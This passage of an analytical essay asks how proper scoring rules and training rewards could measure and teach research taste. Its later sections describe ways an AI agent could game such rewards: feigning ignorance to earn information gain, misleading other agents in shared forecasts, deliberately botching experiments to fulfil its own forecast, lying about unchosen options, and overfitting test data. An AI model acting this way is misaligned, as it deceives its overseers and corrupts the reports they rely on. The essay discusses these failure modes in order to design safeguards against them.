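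Baig and colleagues generated each proposal from a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it agreed on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig's team found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite being instructed not to. The models tended to accept the question as framed, while the researchers were free to prefer a proposal that departed from it.

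A perfect forecaster of these preferences would be useful to a laboratory that wants quick feedback from people like these ten researchers. But the benchmark leaves out the proposals that divide experts, which may include the most original ones. It also can't show whether the experts were right, because nobody carried out the proposals.

The table compares the accuracy of human experts and models in predicting these three stand-ins.

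| Stand-in for worth | Random guessing | Human experts | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two papers gets more citations | 25% | not tested | 82.7% |
| Tier of journal (management) | 25% | 41.6% | 59.2% |
| Which proposal a researcher prefers (AI safety) | 50% | 77% | 60% |

Guessing scores only 25% on citations because Tong's team showed each pair in both orders and required the right answer both times. The models in the first two rows had trained on thousands of past outcomes, while Fable 5 had no special training in predicting researchers' preferences. So the table is better evidence that models can learn a community's preferences from a large record than that some preferences are easier to predict.

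### What a field will value and what it should

Even a perfect forecast of a stand-in for worth, such as citations, leaves open whether the work is worth doing, because predicting what a field will value is different from judging what it should value. A researcher can say without contradiction, "This paper will get 500 citations, and it's a waste of time." A perfect forecast does settle the narrower question of whether an experiment will work.

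In the early twentieth century, for example, eugenics (the attempt to improve populations by controlling who has children) had journals, university posts and prominent supporters. Someone in 1910 who accurately forecast scientific opinion over the next 15 years would have rated it a promising subject. A scientist who thought it was misguided would have forecast opinion less accurately but shown better judgment.

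Tong and colleagues defend relying on the community's verdict by citing David Hume, who argued that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. But Hume's judges had to be experienced, observant and free from prejudice, so their verdict isn't the same as popularity. Citation counts weight every citing paper equally, whether or not its authors meet Hume's conditions.

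Defenders of the prediction view can use the example of eugenics to support it. Part of the reason we now know eugenics was misguided is that later scientists and historians knew more than people did in 1910. Defenders can therefore propose forecasting what well-informed people will think much later, as Robin Hanson does with markets on the verdicts of future historians. Kitcher thought research should pursue the problems that representatives of the public would choose after a discussion in which they learned about the science and one another's needs, and a forecaster could also try to predict that choice.

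This is the defenders' best answer on strategic taste. Later judges can see what a line of work led to, and present-day experts don't seem to be especially good at telling what is worthwhile. The 48 management experts agreed barely more than chance would predict on which tier a pitch belonged in, though they agreed moderately on which pitches were better than others. The more senior or more confident experts were no more accurate. When well-informed later judges disagree with a researcher about what matters, the researcher usually has good reason to reconsider.

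Still, later opinion is fallible evidence of a problem's worth. Historians tend to study work that somebody developed, so they may never hear of a good question that everyone ignored. They also judge the past by their own interests and fashions, so a forecaster rewarded for predicting their verdict would do best to predict those fashions too.

### When forecasts shape opinion

A forecast can also help bring about the result it predicts. Suppose two problems are equally worth studying, and each attracts ten citations for every laboratory that works on it. A funder uses an AI model to predict which will be cited more, then funds work on that problem. Nine of the ten laboratories choose the funded problem, so it gets 90 citations and the other gets ten. The model would have been right whichever problem it picked, so its accuracy is no evidence that the funded problem was better.

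Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. A forecaster with enough influence could get a better score by promoting whichever problem would produce the most predictable result.

Researchers respond to what funders and journals expect, so forecasts about which research matters could change what they work on. Social scientists have long faced a similar difficulty. *Do We Have an Erdos Problem?*, an essay on whether social science has any problems as precise as those in mathematics, gives the example of the finding that democracies rarely fight each other. American presidents cited it to justify expanding NATO and invading Iraq, so a finding about countries' behavior became a reason to change it.

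AI reviewers could make the problem worse. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports on a study in which Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared 134 human reviews of papers with reviews by a Claude model. When former journal editors compared ten of these pairs, they preferred the AI review 87% of the time. But King and Worthington warn that AI models lean toward conventional ideas and could make science more uniform. If journals came to rely on such reviews, a model trained to predict journal decisions would partly be predicting other models' reviews. Its accuracy might rise as the range of research narrowed, and the field would lose the variety that Kuhn thought kept it from committing entirely to one theory.

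Funders could reduce the feedback by keeping forecasts sealed until the results are in, or by choosing some projects at random, much as Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned ideas to researchers. A random choice would also let researchers find out what some unpopular problems could lead to. But judges would still follow their own fashions, and random choice would work only for problems that someone has already posed.

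## Which parts of taste can a scoring rule reward?

Once someone has posed a problem and defined its possible outcomes, a proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to state honest probabilities. The proof for the Brier score is short and also shows what the score does not determine.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. The expected Brier score is then

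q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

because both sides multiply out to p² − 2pq + q. The forecaster can change only (p − q)², which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does best by stating q, which is what makes the rule proper. If q is the true probability, (p − q)² is the excess loss, meaning the part of the expected score that comes from inaccuracy. Even a perfect forecaster has to accept the rest.

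The term q(1 − q) depends only on the question. It is 0.25 for an event with an even chance and 0.0099 for one with a 99% chance, so a forecaster who picks the questions can score well by choosing trivial ones. Suppose 99% of a laboratory's training runs finish without crashing, and a careless forecaster gives each run a 90% chance of finishing. The forecaster's expected score is 0.0081 + 0.0099 = 0.018. A perfect forecaster of experiments with even chances would have an expected score of 0.25, no better than someone who always says 50%.

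A laboratory can prevent this by giving every forecaster the same questions. It could also measure how much each forecast improves on a reference forecast, since q(1 − q) then cancels out. But the reference has to be good. If it is always 50%, the careless forecaster improves on it by 0.232 per question, while the perfect forecaster of even chances can't improve on it. Even an excellent reference would only encourage people to look for questions that others get wrong, and some of those questions don't matter.

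The same problem arises when a laboratory asks an adviser to recommend an experiment and forecast its result. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, give an example in which the best action has several equally likely outcomes and a bad action has only one possible outcome. An adviser paid according to the Brier score does best by recommending the bad action. Choosing among the five experiments on long documents, such an adviser would recommend the repeat.

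### Scores as averages over decisions

Propriety also doesn't determine which proper rule to use. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that proper rules often rank forecasters differently, and that there is no obvious reason to prefer one to the others. Schervish proved a theorem in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989) that can help with the choice. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted average of the losses from simple decisions.

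Each of these decisions has a threshold, t. Suppose a researcher can pay 1 unit for an experiment that returns 10 units if it succeeds. The researcher should go ahead if the chance of success is at least 0.1, so t = 0.1. Someone who relies on a forecast p can go wrong in two ways. If p is below t and the experiment would have succeeded, the researcher misses a net gain of 9. If p is at or above t and the experiment fails, the researcher wastes 1. Dividing by the 10 units at stake gives losses of 0.9 and 0.1, or in general:

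loss from a missed success (p below t) = 1 − t

loss from a wasted attempt (p at or above t) = t

The theorem, in the form that *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses, is then

score = integral from t = 0 to t = 1 of w(t) × loss at threshold t

where w(t) is the weight that the rule puts on decisions with threshold t. For the Brier score, w(t) is 2 at every threshold. If the event happens, a forecast of p causes a loss of 1 − t at every threshold above p, and the integral of 2(1 − t) from p to 1 is (1 − p)². If the event doesn't happen, the integral of 2t from 0 to p is p². For the logarithmic rule, w(t) is 1/(t(1 − t)), which, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes, grows without limit near 0 and 1.

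Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, interprets the weight as how likely someone is to face a decision with that threshold, multiplied by how much is at stake. The Brier score then suits someone who expects to face all thresholds equally often and with equal stakes. A homeowner buying fire insurance needs something closer to the logarithmic rule, because a 1% chance of fire and a 0.01% chance call for very different insurance. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella mostly needs to know whether the chance of rain is above or below about a half, so a rule that emphasises the middle is better. Researchers who consider many long shots, like the redesign with a 10% chance, need accuracy at low thresholds.

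The theorem also means a laboratory could score people's choices without asking for probabilities. *One-Bit Threshold Queries* shows how to estimate a forecaster's score by drawing a threshold at random and asking only whether the forecast is above or below it. Similarly, a laboratory could draw a random cost for each proposal, ask a researcher whether to run it at that cost, and record the loss. If all thresholds were equally likely, the average loss would be half the researcher's Brier score.

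The best formal support for the prediction view is that when a researcher accepts or rejects single proposals with known payoffs, choosing well across all thresholds is the same as forecasting well. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) also describes the reverse link, in which any decision problem with bounded payoffs produces a bounded proper score. But a laboratory doesn't face all thresholds equally often, so a forecaster with a better average score can be worse at the decisions the laboratory does face.

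### A more accurate forecaster who chooses worse

Suppose a laboratory is considering two proposals, a long shot and a safe one. Each costs 1 unit and pays 10 if it succeeds, so the laboratory should accept any proposal with at least a 0.1 chance of success. The table shows each proposal's true chance of success and the estimates of two forecasters, A and B.

| | Long shot | Safe proposal | Total excess Brier loss | Expected loss from choices |
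|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance | 0.12 | 0.90 | – | – |
| A's forecast | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| B's forecast | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0 |

A scores better, with an excess Brier loss of (0.02 − 0.12)² = 0.01 against B's (0.70 − 0.90)² = 0.04. But anyone who follows A rejects the long shot, which was worth 0.12 × 10 − 1 = 0.2 units. Following B means accepting both proposals and losing nothing, even though B underestimates the safe one's probability by 0.20.

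Schervish's theorem explains why. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) applies the same weighted average to excess losses. An inaccurate forecast leads to a worse decision only if the threshold lies between the forecast and the true probability. A's error runs from 0.02 to 0.12, which includes the laboratory's threshold of 0.1, while B's runs from 0.70 to 0.90, where the laboratory has no decision thresholds.

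If success were worth only 1.25 units, the threshold would be 0.8. A's forecasts would then lead to the right choices, while B's would lead the laboratory to reject the safe proposal and lose 0.125 units. Changing the scoring rule can also reverse the ranking. Under the logarithmic rule, which puts more weight on low thresholds, B does slightly better, with an excess loss of 0.116 compared with A's 0.120.

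The laboratory could put all the weight on the threshold it cares about. The rule would still be proper, but it would no longer penalise a forecaster who said 0.12 for both proposals, which would matter if the laboratory could fund only one. To choose the weights well, somebody has to know which decisions are coming and what success would be worth. Forecasters can't learn this from the scoring rule, because the laboratory has to know it already to design the rule.

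### Forecasts that decide what to run

A's mistake might never show up in A's record. If the laboratory follows A, it never runs the long shot, so the forecast of 0.02 never resolves and only the accurate forecast of 0.90 gets a score. If it follows B, it runs both proposals and B's error on the safe one counts. A would then have the better record, even though A's advice cost the laboratory money.

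The proof that the Brier score is proper assumes that a question will resolve regardless of the forecast. This assumption fails when forecasts determine which experiments to run, and forecasters may then do better by lying. Suppose a laboratory will run either the retraining or the redesign, whichever has the higher forecast, and score only that forecast. If a forecaster honestly gives 40% for the retraining and 10% for the redesign, the laboratory runs the retraining and the forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.24. If the forecaster instead says 5% for the retraining, the laboratory runs the redesign, so the false 5% is never scored and the forecaster expects a better score of 0.09.

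In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that if a decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honesty about every option the only best strategy for a single forecaster. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) extends the result to a more general setting, where a proper scoring rule can't strictly reward honest forecasts for actions that nobody takes.

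Paying forecasters only for improving on an earlier forecast doesn't solve the problem either. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current market forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert says so, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind can't make a profit, the company invests in solar, the worse choice, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point.

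This example uses the rule Robin Hanson proposed for such markets in 1999, which cancels all bets on the options not chosen. His conditional markets in papers, people and projects would have the same weakness if a decision-maker always followed their prices.

Chen and colleagues proved that strict honesty in such a market requires the decision-maker to give every option some chance of being chosen. The remedy is to choose partly at random and divide each score by the probability of the option that was chosen. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students have no reason to neglect any question if each one might be graded and rarely graded questions count for proportionally more.

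For example, the laboratory could run the experiment with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. When it ran the less favoured experiment, it would multiply the score by ten. The honest forecaster's expected total would be 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 whichever experiment was favoured. Saying 5% for the retraining would raise this to about 0.45, so the forecaster would no longer gain by lying.

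In exchange, the laboratory has to accept some worse choices, which lower its chance of a success from 40% to 37%. It could run the less favoured experiment less often, but each run would then count for more and the scores would be noisier. If it ran 5% of the proposals it had rejected, it would need about 3,500 proposals like the long shot, of which it would run about 170, to show that A's forecast of 0.02 was worse than 0.12 with a difference of twice the standard error. That would be practical only for very short experiments.

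*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows one way to avoid random choices. If two forecasters compete for a fixed total reward, a decision-maker can always take the best option in equilibrium. Alternatively, the laboratory can ask an adviser for a recommendation instead of a full set of forecasts. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the adviser should then be paid a share of the project's value. This gives the adviser a reason to recommend the best option and can also reward an honest estimate of its expected value. But also rewarding accuracy about other details, such as how widely the outcomes might vary, would distort the recommendation.

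The incentive to lie matters only when the same forecasts determine which experiments run. AI developers can avoid this incentive by training models on experiments that somebody else chose, or by running every proposal, as Kanke and Bansal's team did. A model trained on experiments that other people chose still gets few results for the kinds of experiment those people avoided.

### Training on proper scores

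Even when every question resolves, a common step in reinforcement learning can make a proper scoring rule improper. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, has a model answer the same question several times, then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The standard version also divides the difference between each answer's reward and the group's average by the spread of the group's rewards.

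The harm is easiest to see in a group of two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that dividing by the spread then preserves which reward is higher, but not by how much. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model's two forecasts are 0.8 and 0.9. If the event happens, the 0.9 forecast has the better Brier score by 0.03. If it doesn't, the 0.9 forecast has the worse score by 0.17. On average it does worse by 0.01, as it should. But if every win counts the same, the 0.9 forecast wins 80% of the time, so the model learns to make exaggerated forecasts.

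Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, worked out the effect for larger groups. When the model's forecasts are mostly above a half, the rewards vary more if the event fails to happen than if it happens. Dividing by the spread therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. If the forecasts in a large group are also close together, their approximation implies that training pushes the model toward

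target odds = true odds × odds of the model's current forecast

For the event with an 80% chance, the true odds are 4 to 1. If a model forecasts 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, training correctly moves it toward 80%. But once it forecasts 80%, the target becomes 16 to 1, or 94%, and then 64 to 1, or 98.5%. Likewise, if the redesign really has a 10% chance, training moves a correct forecast toward 1.2%, which could make a worthwhile project look hopeless. Schervish's theorem implies that this holds for any smooth proper rule, because the weight w(t) multiplies both spreads and cancels out.

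In simulations, Bereket and Leskovec found that models trained this way ended up giving the lowest or highest probability available. They then trained a small language model on data from a real experiment in which biologists had reduced the activity of individual genes. The model had to predict whether each reduction would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in the cell. The average gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

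Omitting the division fixes this, but the training questions also have to resemble the ones the model will be used on. Bereket and Leskovec used equal numbers of strong and negligible effects, although strong effects are rare in the full data. A model calibrated on their questions would probably overestimate the chance of a strong effect if a biologist used it to screen randomly chosen genes.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, confirmed the effect in forecasts of world events. Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, dividing by the spread made probabilities worse as training went on but left accuracy largely unchanged. They also showed that with more than two possible outcomes, the bias could in theory make forecasts too cautious, though their models became too confident.

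Ye and colleagues' main experiment bears more directly on taste, because their model had to gather its own evidence. The model forecast 1,028 events from a prediction market, each on several dates before it resolved. On each date, it could search only news published by then. On new events, its Brier score, which adds up the errors over all possible outcomes, improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. The outcome the model rated most likely was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. The market's forecasts were still better than the model's.

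A forecaster can fall short by failing to find the relevant evidence or by drawing the wrong probabilities from it. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues gave the articles the model had found before and after training to several forecasters who couldn't search. Every forecaster did better with the later articles, by 0.011 to 0.016 points, which is only about a tenth to a sixth of the benefit they got from the earlier articles. With the same articles, the trained model beat its untrained version by about 0.06 points. So most of the improvement came from drawing better probabilities from the evidence, but some came from finding better evidence.

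This is modest evidence for the prediction view. The reward depended only on forecasts, yet the model got better at choosing what to read, which is a little like choosing experiments. The comparison is limited because searching takes almost no effort and the question was fixed in advance. Training can also have the opposite effect when the model doesn't choose its evidence. A rival system trained to forecast from supplied articles made only 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model.

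That system comes from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which trained models to name an outcome themselves and state their confidence in it. Rewarding only the Brier score worked less well on hard questions. A correct answer given with low confidence earned almost nothing, so there was little incentive to guess. Adding a point for each correct answer produced better results, and the model then answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still scores best by reporting its confidence honestly. Researchers similarly need to be willing to suggest explanations that are probably wrong.

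Other experiments brought the training closer to live research. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained agents for eight days on questions about future events, using the Brier score as the reward once the outcomes were known, and the agents' forecasts improved. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) trained a model to predict how much a rewritten program would speed up a calculation on a graphics processor. One of its rewards gave partial credit for forecasts close to the measured speed-up. But the training examples included only programs that ran successfully, so the model couldn't learn to predict failures from that reward.

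A good score also doesn't guarantee good reasoning. If an event with a 30% chance happens, a model that called it likely gets a better score than one that correctly said 30%. These errors cancel out over many questions, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that rewarding single outcomes can teach a model to write reasoning that merely rationalises those outcomes. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule's team had to train their models on examples of written reasoning before reinforcement learning would produce coherent explanations.

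### Rewards beyond accuracy

A laboratory could try to reward the choice of experiments more directly by asking an agent for forecasts before and after each experiment and rewarding the information gained. But the agent could then profit by pretending to know less than it did. Suppose it is already 90% sure that length causes the errors on long documents. It says 50%, flips a coin as its experiment, and then says 90%. Its expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.09, and it appears to have learned 0.53 bits from the coin. If the laboratory measured only how certain the agent became, without checking whether it was right, the agent could just claim to be certain.

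A better reward would measure how much an experiment improves other people's later forecasts. The laboratory could write questions about long documents, hide the questions from the agent, and give the agent's results to independent forecasters. The agent's reward would be the improvement in the forecasters' scores. Ye and colleagues used essentially this test to compare the articles, though they didn't train on it. An agent that chose informative experiments and explained the results clearly would do well. The filler experiment would earn nothing if it was as uninformative as forecaster Y expected.

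This reward is harder to cheat, but the agent could still guess the likely hidden questions and run experiments that answered them almost directly. It would also have no reason to investigate an anomaly that none of the questions covered. Work that only helps later is also hard to reward. In one version of *AlphaBet*, the model kept a notebook to help with its later forecasts, but each forecast earned a separate reward and the notes earned none. That version did slightly worse than the one without a notebook, possibly for this reason.

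If several agents share their forecasts and each is rewarded for improving on the previous one, an agent can gain by misleading the others. Suppose the shared forecast is 0.5 and an agent believes the true chance is 0.8. An honest correction would earn an expected 0.09. The agent could instead say 0.2 and lose an expected 0.27. If another agent took this as evidence and lowered the forecast to 0.1, the first could then correct it to 0.8 and earn 0.49, for a net gain of 0.22. Chen and colleagues note that experts in prediction markets can profit in this way. Letting each agent make only one forecast would prevent this, but agents could not then correct their own honest mistakes.

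Realised progress, such as a higher benchmark score or a cheaper way to train a model, is closest to what the laboratory wants. Oesterheld and Conitzer also recommend this kind of reward. An agent rewarded in proportion to progress has no reason to favour predictable experiments, and the reward covers everything that contributes to success, including having the idea.

The main difficulty is that progress depends heavily on luck. Suppose one agent's long shots succeed 12% of the time and another's succeed 8% of the time. Each would need to complete about 450 projects before the difference was twice its standard error. An agent rewarded for progress would therefore learn strategic taste very slowly unless the projects were short. Developers can reward agents more often by using predicted progress, but they have to keep correcting the predictor with real results, as Lin and colleagues did.

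Agents can also raise a measured score without making progress. They can try many small changes and keep whichever scored well by chance, or adapt a solution to the quirks of the test data. Hidden test data, like that in TasteVal, helps against both. But even an honest agent will neglect benefits that the measure leaves out, such as an explanation that would help another team.

Any of these rewards can go wrong if the forecaster also runs the experiment, because an agent that has forecast failure can make the forecast come true by doing the work badly. Oesterheld and Conitzer similarly warn against letting advisers bet against a project they have a say in. The simplest protection is to have one agent forecast and another run the experiment, with no shared reward.

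### What a score can reward

The table sorts the parts of taste by how a score could reward them. A score rewards an ability directly if the ability consists of doing well on the questions. It rewards one through a stand-in if it measures something else that usually goes with the ability.

| Part of taste | Can a score reward it? | How, and within what limits |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting results | Directly | A proper rule scores forecasts of experiments that somebody runs, if the outcomes are clear. |
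| Choosing experiments | Through a stand-in | The score can measure improvement in other people's forecasts or progress on a fixed goal. It is direct only for accepting or rejecting single proposals with known payoffs. |
| Interpreting results | Directly in part | Forecasts can cover whether a difference will reappear in a repeat, or which repair will work. They can't reward noticing an anomaly that nobody asked about. |
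| Generating ideas | Through a stand-in | The score can measure how well proposals do when tried, or how well a judge expects them to do. An idea that nobody proposes earns nothing. |
| Framing problems | Mostly not at all | A rule needs a question before it can score an answer. A new framing earns a reward only if it also improves forecasts on existing questions. |
| Judging worth | Only through a stand-in | Forecasts can cover citations, journal decisions or later verdicts. Someone still has to decide whether these are worth pursuing. |
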